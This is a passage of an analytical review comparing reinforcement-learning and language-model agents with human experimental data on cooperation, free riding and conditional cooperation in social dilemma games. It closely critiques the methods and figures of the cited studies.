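Chance also separated identical agents in a study of social dilemmas. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, trained populations of 30 agents, who played in groups of five. In one game, HarvestPatch, apples grow back only if players leave some unpicked. In the other, Clean Up, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. Each agent has a target for how rewards should be divided, expressed as an angle:

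reward angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

utility = own reward − w × |target angle − reward angle|.

A target of 0° means all the reward should go to the agent itself, 45° means the agent and the others should get equal shares, and 90° means everything should go to the others. The weight w sets how much the target matters.

In some populations all 30 agents had a target of 90°. They cannot all reach it, because some agent has to receive the reward. If one agent in a group of five eats all the apples, the other four are exactly at 90°, while the eater is at 0° but gets the reward from the apples. McKee and colleagues found that a few agents did specialise in taking the rewards. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards and 0 means that one agent gets everything, these populations scored 0.29 in HarvestPatch and 0.41 in Clean Up.

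This division of roles is emergent, since nothing in the settings determined who would eat. It has little to do with human free riding, though, because it arose in populations made up entirely of pure altruists, and the agents that ate were acting against their own preferences.

Random starting values are another source of chance. Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners all used the same rule, yet some pairs learned to cooperate and others to defect. This variety also emerged, but the differences were between pairs that never met, whereas the volunteers in Madrid differed within a single lattice. Starting values can also amount to built-in types if training changes them little, as with the random identities that Jung and Hoey gave their BayesACT agents.

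### Learning rates and partners

There is less evidence on differences in learning rates. In Cimini and Sánchez's simulations, the rate mostly affected how quickly behaviour settled. Among Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners, however, a low rate made constant defection far more common. A population of slow and fast learners might therefore contain several types. This mix would be partly emergent, because the modeller would choose the spread of rates but not the behaviour each rate leads to. The mix would be more convincing if the spread came from separate measurements of how quickly people learn.

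An agent's partners can change what it learns even if its reward and learning rule stay the same. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, simulated populations of 16 deep Q-learners that chose their partners and then played a prisoner's dilemma with them. Of the nine kinds of reward, one was selfish (the game's payoff alone), four were prosocial and four were antisocial. Each population had eight agents with one kind of reward and one agent with each of the others.

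Selfish agents learned to defect most of the time in most populations. But when most of the population was rewarded for equal payoffs, the selfish agent cooperated almost 40% of the time. The agent learned how much to cooperate, though this differed between populations because the researchers had assigned its partners different rewards.

Madhushani and colleagues also trained a selfish agent against their four agents with different social preferences. In a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator and defecting is the safe choice, the selfish agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma, it always defected. Its partners cooperated or defected regardless of what it did, so it had nothing to gain by cooperating. Varied partners can therefore produce conditional cooperation in this game only if some of them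 respond to what the learner does.

Having different partners is a more plausible cause of lasting differences between agents on a fixed network, where everyone has different neighbours, than in a population where partners keep changing. Partners probably don't fully explain the differences between people, because Houser and Kurzban found that individuals behaved similarly from game to game even though their partners changed.

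### Different rewards

Researchers usually make agents differ by giving them different rewards. McKee and colleagues trained 80 mixed populations in each game, drawing the agents' target angles from normal distributions with averages between 15° and 75°. They then examined one successful population per game, with an average target of 75°. In Clean Up, each additional degree in an agent's target was associated with about 1.7 more units of pollution cleaned per episode. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch.

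The preferences assigned to the agents largely determine their order from least to most cooperative, but not how much a given preference matters. In Clean Up, mixed populations with an average target of 45° or less earned almost nothing, those with 60° earned about 320 points and those with 75° earned about 1,940. A modeller could not have predicted these results from the angles. The study shows that different preferences can produce different behaviour, but McKee and colleagues did not compare their agents with human data, so it remains open whether the resulting mix is humanlike.

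A bigger problem is that the most common human type is the conditional cooperator, and different rewards have mainly produced agents that cooperate or defect unconditionally. The reward in Madhushani and colleagues' study suggests why:

reward = own payoff × cos θ + other's payoff × sin θ.

The payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. For an agent with angle θ facing a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 cos θ + 3 sin θ and defecting is worth 5 cos θ, so cooperating is better if tan θ is above 2/3, or θ is above about 34°. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5 sin θ and defecting is worth cos θ + sin θ, so cooperating is better if θ is above about 14°. The four agents had angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. Within a single encounter, the agents at −15° and 0° therefore do better by defecting whatever the other player does, and those at 60° and 75° do better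 by cooperating.

No angle would make an agent prefer to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Between 14° and 34°, it would prefer to defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors. But this depends on the payoffs. With T = 50, R = 48, P = 25 and S = 12, as in one of Kasberger and colleagues' games, any angle between about 3° and 27° makes an agent prefer conditional cooperation. It would be worth testing whether agents with angles below, within and above that range become free riders, conditional cooperators and unconditional cooperators, respectively.

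Tennant and colleagues tried to reward conditional cooperation directly. Their "deontological" agent loses 5 points whenever it defects against a partner who cooperated last time, and gets 0 otherwise. It ignores the game's own payoffs, so it has no reason to defect against a defector. It learned to cooperate almost always. It also learned to choose defectors as partners, because it could never break its rule with them, and they exploited it. Agents rewarded for equality come closer to conditional cooperation in principle, since matching the partner's move always gives equal payoffs. Their cooperation did vary with the population they were in, but Tennant and colleagues did not report how they responded to a partner's last move, and the study used no human data.

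### Prosocial agents and prosocial people

Duggins, Stewart and Eliasmith (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning, Social Value Orientation, and Decision Making*, compared agents that had different rewards to different kinds of people. They used the trust game, in which an investor receives ten coins and sends some of them to a trustee. The trustee gets triple the number sent and decides how many to return. A game lasts five turns.

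The participants played 30 games online against software that rewarded generosity and punished greed. Afterwards, 83 said they had tried to earn as much as possible for themselves, and 115 said they had wanted a high score for both players. Duggins and colleagues called the first group "proself" and the second "prosocial". Because they were asked after the games, some participants may have chosen the answer that fitted how they had just played.

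The agents faced the same software. Their reward on each turn was

reward = own coins + a × other's coins − b × |own coins − other's coins|,

where a is altruism and b is aversion to inequality. Both were 0 for proself agents and random numbers between 0 and 0.5 for prosocial ones. Learning rates and discount factors also varied modestly between agents. There were two designs: a deep Q-network and an "instance-based" learner, which estimates the value of an action from memories of similar situations.

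| Prosocial compared with proself | People | Deep Q-network | Instance-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of available coins sent | +15 points | +8 points | +3 points |
| Chance of sending less than a fifth on the last turn as trustee | −16 points | −34 points | −22 points |

All the differences are in the same direction as in humans, but at least for the last turn this follows from the reward formula. Suppose the investor has sent all ten coins and the trustee holds 30. Each coin returned, up to 15, costs the trustee 1, adds a for altruism and reduces the inequality by 2, which is worth 2b. Returning coins therefore increases the trustee's reward only if a + 2b is greater than 1. If a and b are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 0.5, this is true of a quarter of prosocial agents and no proself ones. The observed differences of 34 and 22 points are fairly close to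 the 25-point difference this predicts.

A stricter test is whether prosocial agents resemble prosocial people more than proself agents do. When Duggins and colleagues compared the whole distribution of generosity, the prosocial agents did not fit significantly better. One reason was that, with greedy partners, prosocial people occasionally invested everything and then quickly went back to investing nothing, whereas prosocial agents kept investing small amounts. The researchers had not tuned the agents to human data, so better weights might improve the fit. They also pooled the choices within each group, so the study does not show whether any individual agent behaved like an individual person. People settled on a strategy within about 15 games, while the agents needed 200 to 400.

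### Clean Up with people and agents

In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also had people play Clean Up. The 120 participants formed 24 groups of five, and each group played seven episodes under each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, each player had a different colour and everyone could see how much the others had recently cleaned, as well as their own record. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked the same and people saw only their own cleaning record.

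The researchers trained 120 agents for each condition, then divided them into 24 groups that also played seven episodes. Besides apples, the agents had a reward for reputation:

reputation reward = −α × (shortfall below the group's average cleaning) − β × (excess above it).

Each agent had a random α between 2.4 and 3.0 and a random β between 0.16 and 0.20, so it lost much more for cleaning less than the group average than for cleaning more than the average by the same amount. If one agent has a recent cleaning level of 10 and the other four have 0, the average is 2. With α = 2.7 and β = 0.18, each of the four loses 5.4 and the cleaner loses 1.44. In the anonymous condition, the agents received very noisy information about cleaning.

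| Group average per episode | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points earned | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

All four measures changed in the same direction for people and agents, and every change was statistically significant. The levels are not comparable because people played episodes twice as long as the agents did, with faster-growing apples. When anonymous, people still earned 80% as much as when they were identifiable, while agents earned 56% as much. Hughes and colleagues describe groups as succeeding when players are identifiable and failing when they are anonymous, which is too strong for people.

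The effect of anonymity on the agents is also not very surprising, because their reputation reward depends on comparing their own cleaning with everyone else's, and the anonymous condition made that comparison unreliable.

Turn-taking may be more informative, because the reward does not explicitly require it and groups could also have divided the river into territories. But the reward does encourage turn-taking, since an agent's cleaning counts for only half as much after about 23 steps, so anyone who stays in the orchard soon falls behind.

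The human scores for turn-taking are weak evidence that people rotated, because a random order would score about the same. The score is 1 minus the average penalty for returning to the river too soon. The penalty is 1 if the same player takes two turns in a row, 0.75 if one other turn comes in between, and then 0.5, 0.25 and 0 as more turns come in between. If each turn went to one of the five players at random, the average penalty would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.75 + 0.128 × 0.5 + 0.102 × 0.25 = 0.41, for a score of 0.59. People scored 0.58 and 0.62, so even identifiable groups were close to a random order on average. The identifiable agents scored 0.75, so they clearly rotated. Human groups with higher scores earned more, so some of them may have rotated deliberately.

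All these similarities are between groups. Hughes and colleagues divided the human records into cooperators and defectors, with the cutoff at 76 steps of cleaning per episode, but only to check that the game was a social dilemma. They did not compare the proportions of cooperators and defectors with those among the trained agents, or check whether the same people free rode in every episode. The random values of α and β were meant to capture differences between individuals, but they vary by only about 11% from the midpoint. Every agent's reward includes a strong penalty for cleaning less than the others, so no agent has the reward function of a committed free rider.

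### Taking the variety from people

Another option is to copy the differences from human records. Skaggs and Crandall did this for their game of giving, keeping and taking tokens. Their agents follow a hand-written strategy with adjustable settings rather than learning from reward, and the researchers fitted those settings to 335 records of people playing. One method fitted the settings to average behaviour. The other produced 100 sets of settings to cover the range of human strategies, and each simulated player received one set.

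Under the better of the two strategies, in which players form and support groups, the average agents' games were 2.7 times as far from the human test games as the varied agents' games. Populations of average agents gave away most of their tokens and became more popular and more equal than human groups. Variety therefore affected how the group behaved, but all of it was built into the agents. The result is still a prediction about groups, because the fitting did not use the 15 test games.

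Skaggs and Crandall also tested individual behaviour, by asking eight experienced players to tell people from agents. Each game had four of each, so every participant judged three people and four agents. They were right 56.7% of the time. The researchers give chance as 57.1%, but that is the score for calling everyone an agent. Labelling four of the seven as agents at random would average 51%, so the participants may have done slightly better than guessing. In these games, the agents used 5% of their tokens for attacks, compared with 15% for the people. The test measures whether a single agent can pass for a person, and an agent could do that even if the population had far too many players of one type.

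## Do language-model agents show the human mix of types?

So far, language-model agents have mostly not shown the human mix of player types. Copies of one model tend to play alike, and when a population does vary, it is usually because researchers gave the agents different prompts or used different models.

Developers train a language model on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They then refine many models with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate as helpful or correct. These agents are therefore partly reinforcement learners, but they were not rewarded for points in a social dilemma. The model stays fixed during a game, and an agent can react to earlier rounds only because the researcher includes them in its prompt. A Q-learner, by contrast, updates its table after every payoff.

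### Copies are not a population

A typical study runs one model many times and counts each run as an agent. Runs differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word. During a game, agents can come to behave more differently as their histories diverge. But unlike a person, an agent has no lasting character, and once the researcher clears its record, it is interchangeable with the others.

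Large samples can therefore be misleading. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 972 agents based on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in public goods games, at temperature zero and without human data. In the first round, agents in the same condition had the same wealth and no history, so copies of the same model should have given nearly the same answer. Adding copies makes the estimate of that answer more precise but does not add a new type of player.

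### Models on a human network

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues came closest to a fair test, because their agents played the Zaragoza game on the volunteers' own networks and for the same payoffs. The researchers labelled the two actions "green" and "brown" in the prompts to make the game harder to recognise. They tested nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and used a version of Llama 4 for their main comparisons because it best matched the human cooperation rate. This selection partly explains the model's average cooperation rate, but not the spread among its agents.

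The table shows average cooperation and the standard deviation between players, both in percentage points. The last column shows the standard deviation that chance alone would produce over 50 rounds if every player cooperated at the agents' average rate.

| Network | People: average | People: spread | Agents: average | Agents: spread | Chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8 | 17.0 | 29.1 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
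| Lattice, new neighbours each round | 29.2 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5 | 15.8 | 31.4 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| Uneven network, new neighbours each round | 32.2 | 20.9 | 36.1 | 8.9 | 6.8 |

On the lattice, the agents differed from each other about as much as they would have if they had all chosen at random with the same probabilities, or even less. They varied nearly as much as people only on the uneven network with fixed neighbours, probably because some agents there had two neighbours and others had up to 16, which gave copies of one model very different experiences. Unequal numbers of neighbours cannot be the main reason people vary, since people varied just as much on the lattice, where everyone had four neighbours.

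The researchers also compared the whole distributions of individual cooperation rates, using the average amount by which rates would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, the distance from the human distribution was 0.074 for coin-tossers with the human average and 0.091 for the Llama agents. The coin-tossers had the advantage of starting with the right average, but a population with humanlike variety should easily have matched the human distribution more closely.

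On the lattice with fixed neighbours, a population in which a fifth of the agents chose at random had the best score, 0.081, compared with 0.085 for the coin-tossers. These similar scores show only that the two populations are about equally far from the people. They do not justify Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' inference that independent choices around a common average can largely explain the human variety there. Chance alone would give identical players with the human average a spread of about 7 points, but the people had a spread of 17.

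The agents' responses to their neighbours also differed from people's and were often steeper. The errors were usually largest after an agent had cooperated, which is when moody conditional cooperation should be clearest.

### Similar averages, different behaviour

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, compared language models with people in a public goods game. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Each copy then divided 20 tokens between itself and its group's pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6. Members of the first group received 20 more tokens to spend on rewards and punishments. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away.

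The human figures come from an experiment that Özgür Gürerk and colleagues published in 2006. The table shows some of the models. The human share of high contributions covers only the final rounds.

| Players | Average contribution | Contributions of 15 or more | Contributions of 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 86% | Not reported | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.71 | 92% | 0% | 0.06 |
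| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 53% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 24% | 69% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 44% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low setting | 9.28 | 0% | 7% | 0.22 |

Copies of Llama 3.3 contributed about as much as people did but almost never punished anyone, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. A newcomer who gave nothing would probably have been punished much more in the human group, although the average contributions don't show this.

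The agents in the last two rows gave the same amount on average, but their play differed even more. The o3-mini agents gave close to 10 tokens round after round. The o1-preview agents mostly gave a lot or almost nothing, and the researchers describe their play as swinging between cooperation and defection.

The paper calls low contributions "free riders", but its percentages count choices, not agents. The 51% for o1-preview is 54 of the 105 contributions that seven agents made in 15 rounds, and no whole number of agents out of seven gives that share. It could mean that about half of the agents always contributed little, or that all of them did so about half the time. The paper therefore compares the agents with people only on average, which doesn't show whether they have the same mix of types.

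The last three rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. As a group they contributed less than the four conventional models, and the researchers conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation. But o1-preview played only one game, and the models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current reasoning models.

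Average contributions by models and people can also be similar at the start of a game and diverge later. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared twelve open-weight models, mostly versions of Qwen with up to 32 billion parameters, with published human averages. In a ten-round public goods game, eight of the eleven models with enough data made first-round contributions within ten percentage points of the human average of 50%. In the last round, none came within ten points of the human average of 15%. Seven models ended with higher contributions than they began with, three stayed level and only one declined.

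Much simpler agents came closer to human behavior. In the public goods game, the contributions of simulated conditional cooperators fell from 48% to 7%. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a Roth-Erev learner cooperated in 42% of rounds, within the human range of 20 to 50%. None of the language models reached that range. But the learner's contributions hardly fell in the public goods game, so it did not match people in both games either.

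Bin Tareaf reports variation between runs, but not between players. However, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B contributed 100% on average in both the first and the last round, so none of their players could have been free riding in those rounds.

The models also responded differently from humans when partners were shuffled. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), human cooperation fell from 56.1% with fixed partners to 28.5% with shuffled ones. Gemma's cooperation fell only from 93% to 88%, Phi's rose from 28% to 50%, and Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions.

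### From averages to strategies

Most comparisons of language models with people look only at averages. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) has a table of fifteen studies of bargaining, cooperation, coordination and auctions, most of them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of that period. Two had no human data. The table mainly lists whether the models were fairer, more cooperative or closer to game theory than people. It rarely gives the size of the difference because it is based on the studies' abstracts. One of the few clear figures is for the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. Only one entry, on a simulated market, covers variation between individuals, and it reports that the models differed from each other less than people did.

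A second paper by the same author, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), compares whole distributions. A level-0 player chooses without strategy, and a player at each higher level gives the best reply to the level just below. "Static" means the agent keeps the same level throughout a game. The study used only the Qwen 2.5 family, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and 360 combinations of settings.

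In one of the two games, players guess a number, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average guess wins. If level-0 players guess 50 on average, level 1 guesses 33 and level 2 guesses 22. The guesses from each version of the model clustered at one or two numbers, while people's guesses spread across several.

The other was a ten-round public goods game, which compared the agents with 96 people from St. Gallen. The largest gap between the agents' and humans' cumulative distributions of contributions averaged 0.40 to 0.52 depending on the model's size, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the agents' rose slightly on average at every size.

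These results support "static" better than "level-k". In this public goods game, every selfish player at level 1 or above should give nothing. Teo instead treats a stronger response to others' contributions as a sign of deeper reasoning, but matching generous partners reflects preference or habit as much as depth of reasoning.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, tried to recognise strategies directly. They trained a neural network on artificial records of four strategies (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift), then applied it to ten-round prisoner's dilemmas between language models:

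- **Claude 3.5 Sonnet:** 31.7% always cooperate and 29.6% win-stay-lose-shift.
- **Llama 3.1 405B:** 46.5% win-stay-lose-shift.
- **Mistral Large:** between 19.7 and 29.9% for each of the four.
- **GPT-4o:** 34.1% win-stay-lose-shift, 26.4% always cooperate and 10.2% always defect.

Some of this apparent mix may come from how the researchers counted strategies. Two agents that cooperate for all ten rounds fit three of the four strategies equally well, and the researchers counted such games under every strategy they fitted, so one game could add to three shares. They also dropped games in which the network classified either player with less than 90% confidence, and they left out grim trigger, a strategy common among people. In the conclusion, they describe Llama as often playing always-defect, which contradicts the paper's results. Since there were no human data, the shares cannot show whether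 any of these models resembles people.

### Asking models for a whole schedule

The strategy method avoids the problem of uneventful games by making an agent state what it would do in every situation. Teo used a version of it with Qwen 2.5. For each extra token that others gave, the 32-billion-parameter model gave another 0.47 to 0.70 tokens depending on temperature, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 that Teo cites for human conditional cooperators. But each slope comes from 20 separate answers at each of 11 contribution levels, and Teo does not join these answers into individual schedules, so a slope of 0.5 could be an average of exact matchers and free riders.

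Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, did collect individual schedules, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. The 540 agents played in groups of four, and each took between 0 and 36 units from a shared store in each of eight rounds. Those still in the game then stated how much they would take for each of ten possible average amounts taken by the others. In one condition, the units had no lasting effect. In another, each agent had a reserve that shrank by 20 units per round, and an agent left the game if its reserve ran out.

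Without the reserve, 92% of the Claude agents, all of the Llama agents and 95% of the Nova agents took less when others took more. The reserve made the Nova agents more varied, with 51% taking less when others took more, 27% taking more and 22% fitting neither pattern. It barely changed the mix for Claude and Llama. No agent in any condition was a free rider, which the researchers defined as someone who always takes the maximum.

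Taking less when others take more is closer to the opposite of conditional cooperation, though Downes and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. Leaving a unit in the store corresponds to contributing one, so a conditional cooperator, who contributes more when others do, would also take more when others take more. The agents were mostly compensating for others' greed, which might save a shared resource but is not reciprocity.

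This changes the comparison with the 44 Zurich students. The researchers put the total variation distance between Nova and the students at 0.48 without the reserve and 0.44 with it. If compensators count as a separate type that the students lacked, the distances rise to 0.95 and 0.67, and the reserve then brings Nova much closer to the students.

Even the corrected distances are weak evidence, because the game was not a social dilemma. Agents always received what they asked for, and what they took did not affect anyone else's result, so they could not exploit each other. Downes and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the human comparison as qualitative. The absence of free riders is still a little surprising, because taking the maximum would have kept every agent solvent, and 47 of the 180 agents with a reserve went bankrupt by taking too little. The agents seem to have responded more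 to the story about a shared store than to the actual payoffs.

All agents in a condition also had the same prompt. The experiment therefore shows how little three models vary when the prompt is held constant, but not whether different prompts would produce free riders.

### Can a researcher add the missing variety?

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to make copies differ, but it adds noise to each choice, which averages out over many rounds, and does not create lasting differences. If every agent cooperates with probability 0.3, the standard deviation of their cooperation rates is 14 percentage points over 10 rounds, 6 over 50 and 5 over 100. Differences between a free rider and a cooperator do not shrink this way. In Teo's Qwen experiments, a higher temperature widened the distribution around a single peak, and giving the Llama agents on the lattice random temperatures had little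 effect on their spread.

Mixing models or settings works better. When Teo pooled different versions of Qwen 2.5, a measure of relative spread rose from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. Models from different companies vary even more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rates changed between generations of a company's models, so a mixture that fits people today may stop fitting after an update.

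The larger problem is that the researcher chooses how many copies of each model to include. A researcher who wants a fifth of the population to defect can use GPT-5 Nano for a fifth of the agents. The mix of types is then an input rather than a result, as in Grujić and colleagues' simulation.

If a persona (a description of a character in the prompt) specifies how an agent should behave, the agent's behavior mostly reflects that instruction. When Huynh and colleagues told agents in a public goods game to be selfish, GPT-4o never cooperated, and Mistral Large and Claude 3.5 Haiku cooperated about 1% and 2% of the time, respectively. In Bin Tareaf's benchmark, Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B never cooperated when given a self-interested persona, though both had cooperated in every round without it.

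Agents given a persona can still behave in ways that its wording does not specify. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gave models an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies cooperated fully with each other but only 2.6% of the time with aggressive ones, which makes them conditional cooperators. The neutral strategies behaved similarly, so the three attitudes produced roughly two types. The conditional response may come from the model, but the shares of the two types depend on how many agents receive each attitude.

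Personas that describe only a person's background don't specify the behaviour being tested, but they seem to add too little variety. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gave 14 models the gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 human participants. In a game that rewarded players for choosing differently from each other, the models still did so significantly less well than people. That was a coordination game, but Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also found little effect from telling agents in the Zaragoza game that they were students or giving them a gender.

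Prompt details that should be irrelevant can greatly change how agents behave. Writing the persona as a table instead of a sentence raised Qwen2.5-7B's contributions by 21 percentage points in Bin Tareaf's benchmark, and listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points. Such changes could make a population of agents look more varied without making it more like a human population.

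Records of how people behaved are a more promising source of personas. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) builds 3,691 profiles from participants' records in 366 public goods games and uses them to simulate other games. The study compares simulated and human groups by how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieve. That measure does not show whether an agent with a free rider's profile still free rides when the rules change.

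## Which human benchmark should an agent be held to?

The human mix of player types changes with the matching protocol, group size, country and players' experience, so agents can match the mix in one group of people but not in another. Which group they should match depends on what the agents are for, and for some purposes they should not aim for a human mix at all.

### How the mix changes with the setting

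The matching protocol made a large difference in contests, which are close relatives of social dilemmas. Players in a contest spend money to win a prize, and each player's chance of winning equals his or her share of the total spending. Everyone would gain if all of them spent less, but each is tempted to outspend the rest. Fallucchi, Mercatanti and Niederreiter (2021), in *Identifying types in contest experiments*, sorted the players from six earlier treatments. In two of these the same four people competed throughout, and in the other four the players met new opponents after every round. Hausladen and colleagues list the resulting shares:

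| Opponents | Reciprocators | Selfish players | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same throughout | 58% | 9% | 32% |
| New each round | 25% | 52% | 22% |

The total variation distance between the two rows is 0.43. The direction of the difference makes sense, because restraint can be repaid only if the same people meet again. But the treatments came from separate experiments with different participants, so matching may not explain the whole difference.

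Group size can change the mix of player types without changing the average contribution. In *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2021) had 633 students in China play a public goods game on their own phones and computers, and repeated the experiment a year later with 585 others. They randomly assigned the students to groups of 10 or 100. In groups of either size, each contributed token returned 0.3 tokens to every member. Average contributions over eight rounds did not differ significantly between the two sizes, but the small groups had significantly more free riders and the large groups significantly more altruists.

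This evidence is weaker than the number of students suggests, because members of a group influence each other and 633 people can have formed at most six groups of 100 in the first experiment. In a second analysis, which estimates long-run behaviour, players in large groups were about 9 percentage points more likely to be altruists, but also 8 points more likely to be "strong" free riders. Large groups may therefore have more extreme players at both ends rather than fewer free riders.

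*Using player types to understand cooperative behaviour under economic and sociocultural heterogeneity* (van Klingeren, 2022) compared 344 people in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands with 144 in India. Groups of four shared a fishing ground that shrank if they fished too much. "Neutral" cooperators kept to a sustainable level whatever the others did.

| Players | Conditional cooperators | Neutral cooperators | Free riders |
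|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Netherlands | 50% | 26% | 23% |
| India | 31% | 35% | 35% |

The distance here is 0.20, no more than the distance between the two fixed-neighbour phases in Madrid, where the same people played twice. The designs also differed. All the sessions included treatments that divided players into groups with different identities, but these were artificial in Europe (a preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky) and real in India (coming from Mumbai or Bangalore). In the Indian treatment that gave players from one city more to invest, only 16% were conditional cooperators. If the four Indian treatments count equally, the other three averaged 36%, so this treatment accounts for about a quarter of the gap between India and Europe.

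Van Klingeren cites a comparison of Austria, the United States and Japan by Kocher and colleagues as evidence that the extent of conditional cooperation differs between countries. She puts the usual share of conditional cooperators in earlier research at 45 to 80%. A target of "about 60%" is therefore an average over many populations, and a good model of one population could miss it by 15 points or more.

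### Does a person keep the same type?

If people carried their type from game to game, researchers could measure it once and use it as a benchmark elsewhere. Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in *Conditional cooperation: Type stability across games*, tested the same people in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing, and a sequential public goods game. People who were conditional cooperators in the first game matched others' contributions in the second much more closely than the other types did. The prisoner's dilemma was less good at identifying selfish players, possibly because it has only two actions, so someone who would give 3 tokens out of 20 has to choose between cooperating fully and defecting.

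People who behave as the same type in two games may still change type when the payoffs change. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2024) varied the payoffs and found more conditional cooperation when defecting gained the player less and when it reduced the other player's payoff more. They also had people play 64 social dilemmas, and estimated each person's concern for others separately from the noise in their choices. Most people placed a positive weight on others' payoffs.

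A fixed concern for others can produce different types in different games. Suppose a woman values another player's money at 0.4 times her own, and the other player has just cooperated. If defecting would gain her 2 and cost the other player 10, she cooperates, because 0.4 × 10 = 4 is more than 2. If defecting would gain her 5 instead, she defects. She counts as a conditional cooperator in the first game and a free rider in the second. Baader and colleagues accordingly call conditional cooperation "not a fixed trait".

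This helps explain how people can differ in lasting ways while the mix of types still shifts with the payoffs. It also suggests that the distribution of people's underlying preferences is a better target for agents than the shares of types in one game. A modeller could try to match that distribution, then check whether the agents change type when people do.

In *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), a University of Oxford press release, the biologist Maxwell Burton-Chellew doubts that fundamentally different social types exist. He thinks it is more useful to study when and where people cooperate than who does, based on an experiment in which people cooperated with computers.

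### Cooperation with computers

In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) used the strategy method but replaced each participant's partners with three computers that contributed at random. The participants knew this and that no other person would gain from their contributions. With the usual endowment and return, they lost 0.6 of each unit they contributed.

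A person who understood this and cared about fairness should have given nothing. Yet of the 72 participants, 36 (50%) gave more when the computers gave more and only 15 (21%) gave nothing throughout, according to figures quoted by ZME Science. These shares resemble those in experiments with human partners. Participants who misunderstood how to maximise their income cooperated more, and the standard control questions did not guarantee that people understood the game.

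The comparison relied on other researchers' data for play with humans. In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) avoided this weakness by having 845 people fill in two schedules, one for human partners and one for computers.

| Partners | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Other | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
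| People | 76% | 10% | 15% | 6.8 of 20 |
| Computers | 69% | 17% | 15% | 6.0 of 20 |

The two mixes are only 0.07 apart, so agents that matched the first row perfectly would also nearly match how people treat machines that cannot benefit. A match with strategy-method shares is therefore poor evidence that agents have learned anything like human reciprocity.

Each person filled in both schedules, so the researchers could also classify people by their two schedules together. They found that 65% were conditional cooperators with both people and computers, and 9% were free riders with both. Only 7% cooperated conditionally with people and gave computers nothing, which is the pattern that a concern for fairness predicts.

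The 7% is a strict count, because giving a computer one token in any of the 21 rows disqualified someone. But there cannot have been another large group who gave generously to people and almost nothing to computers. If the 7% gave people about 7 tokens on average, their drop to zero for computers already accounts for 0.5 of the overall fall of 0.8 tokens.

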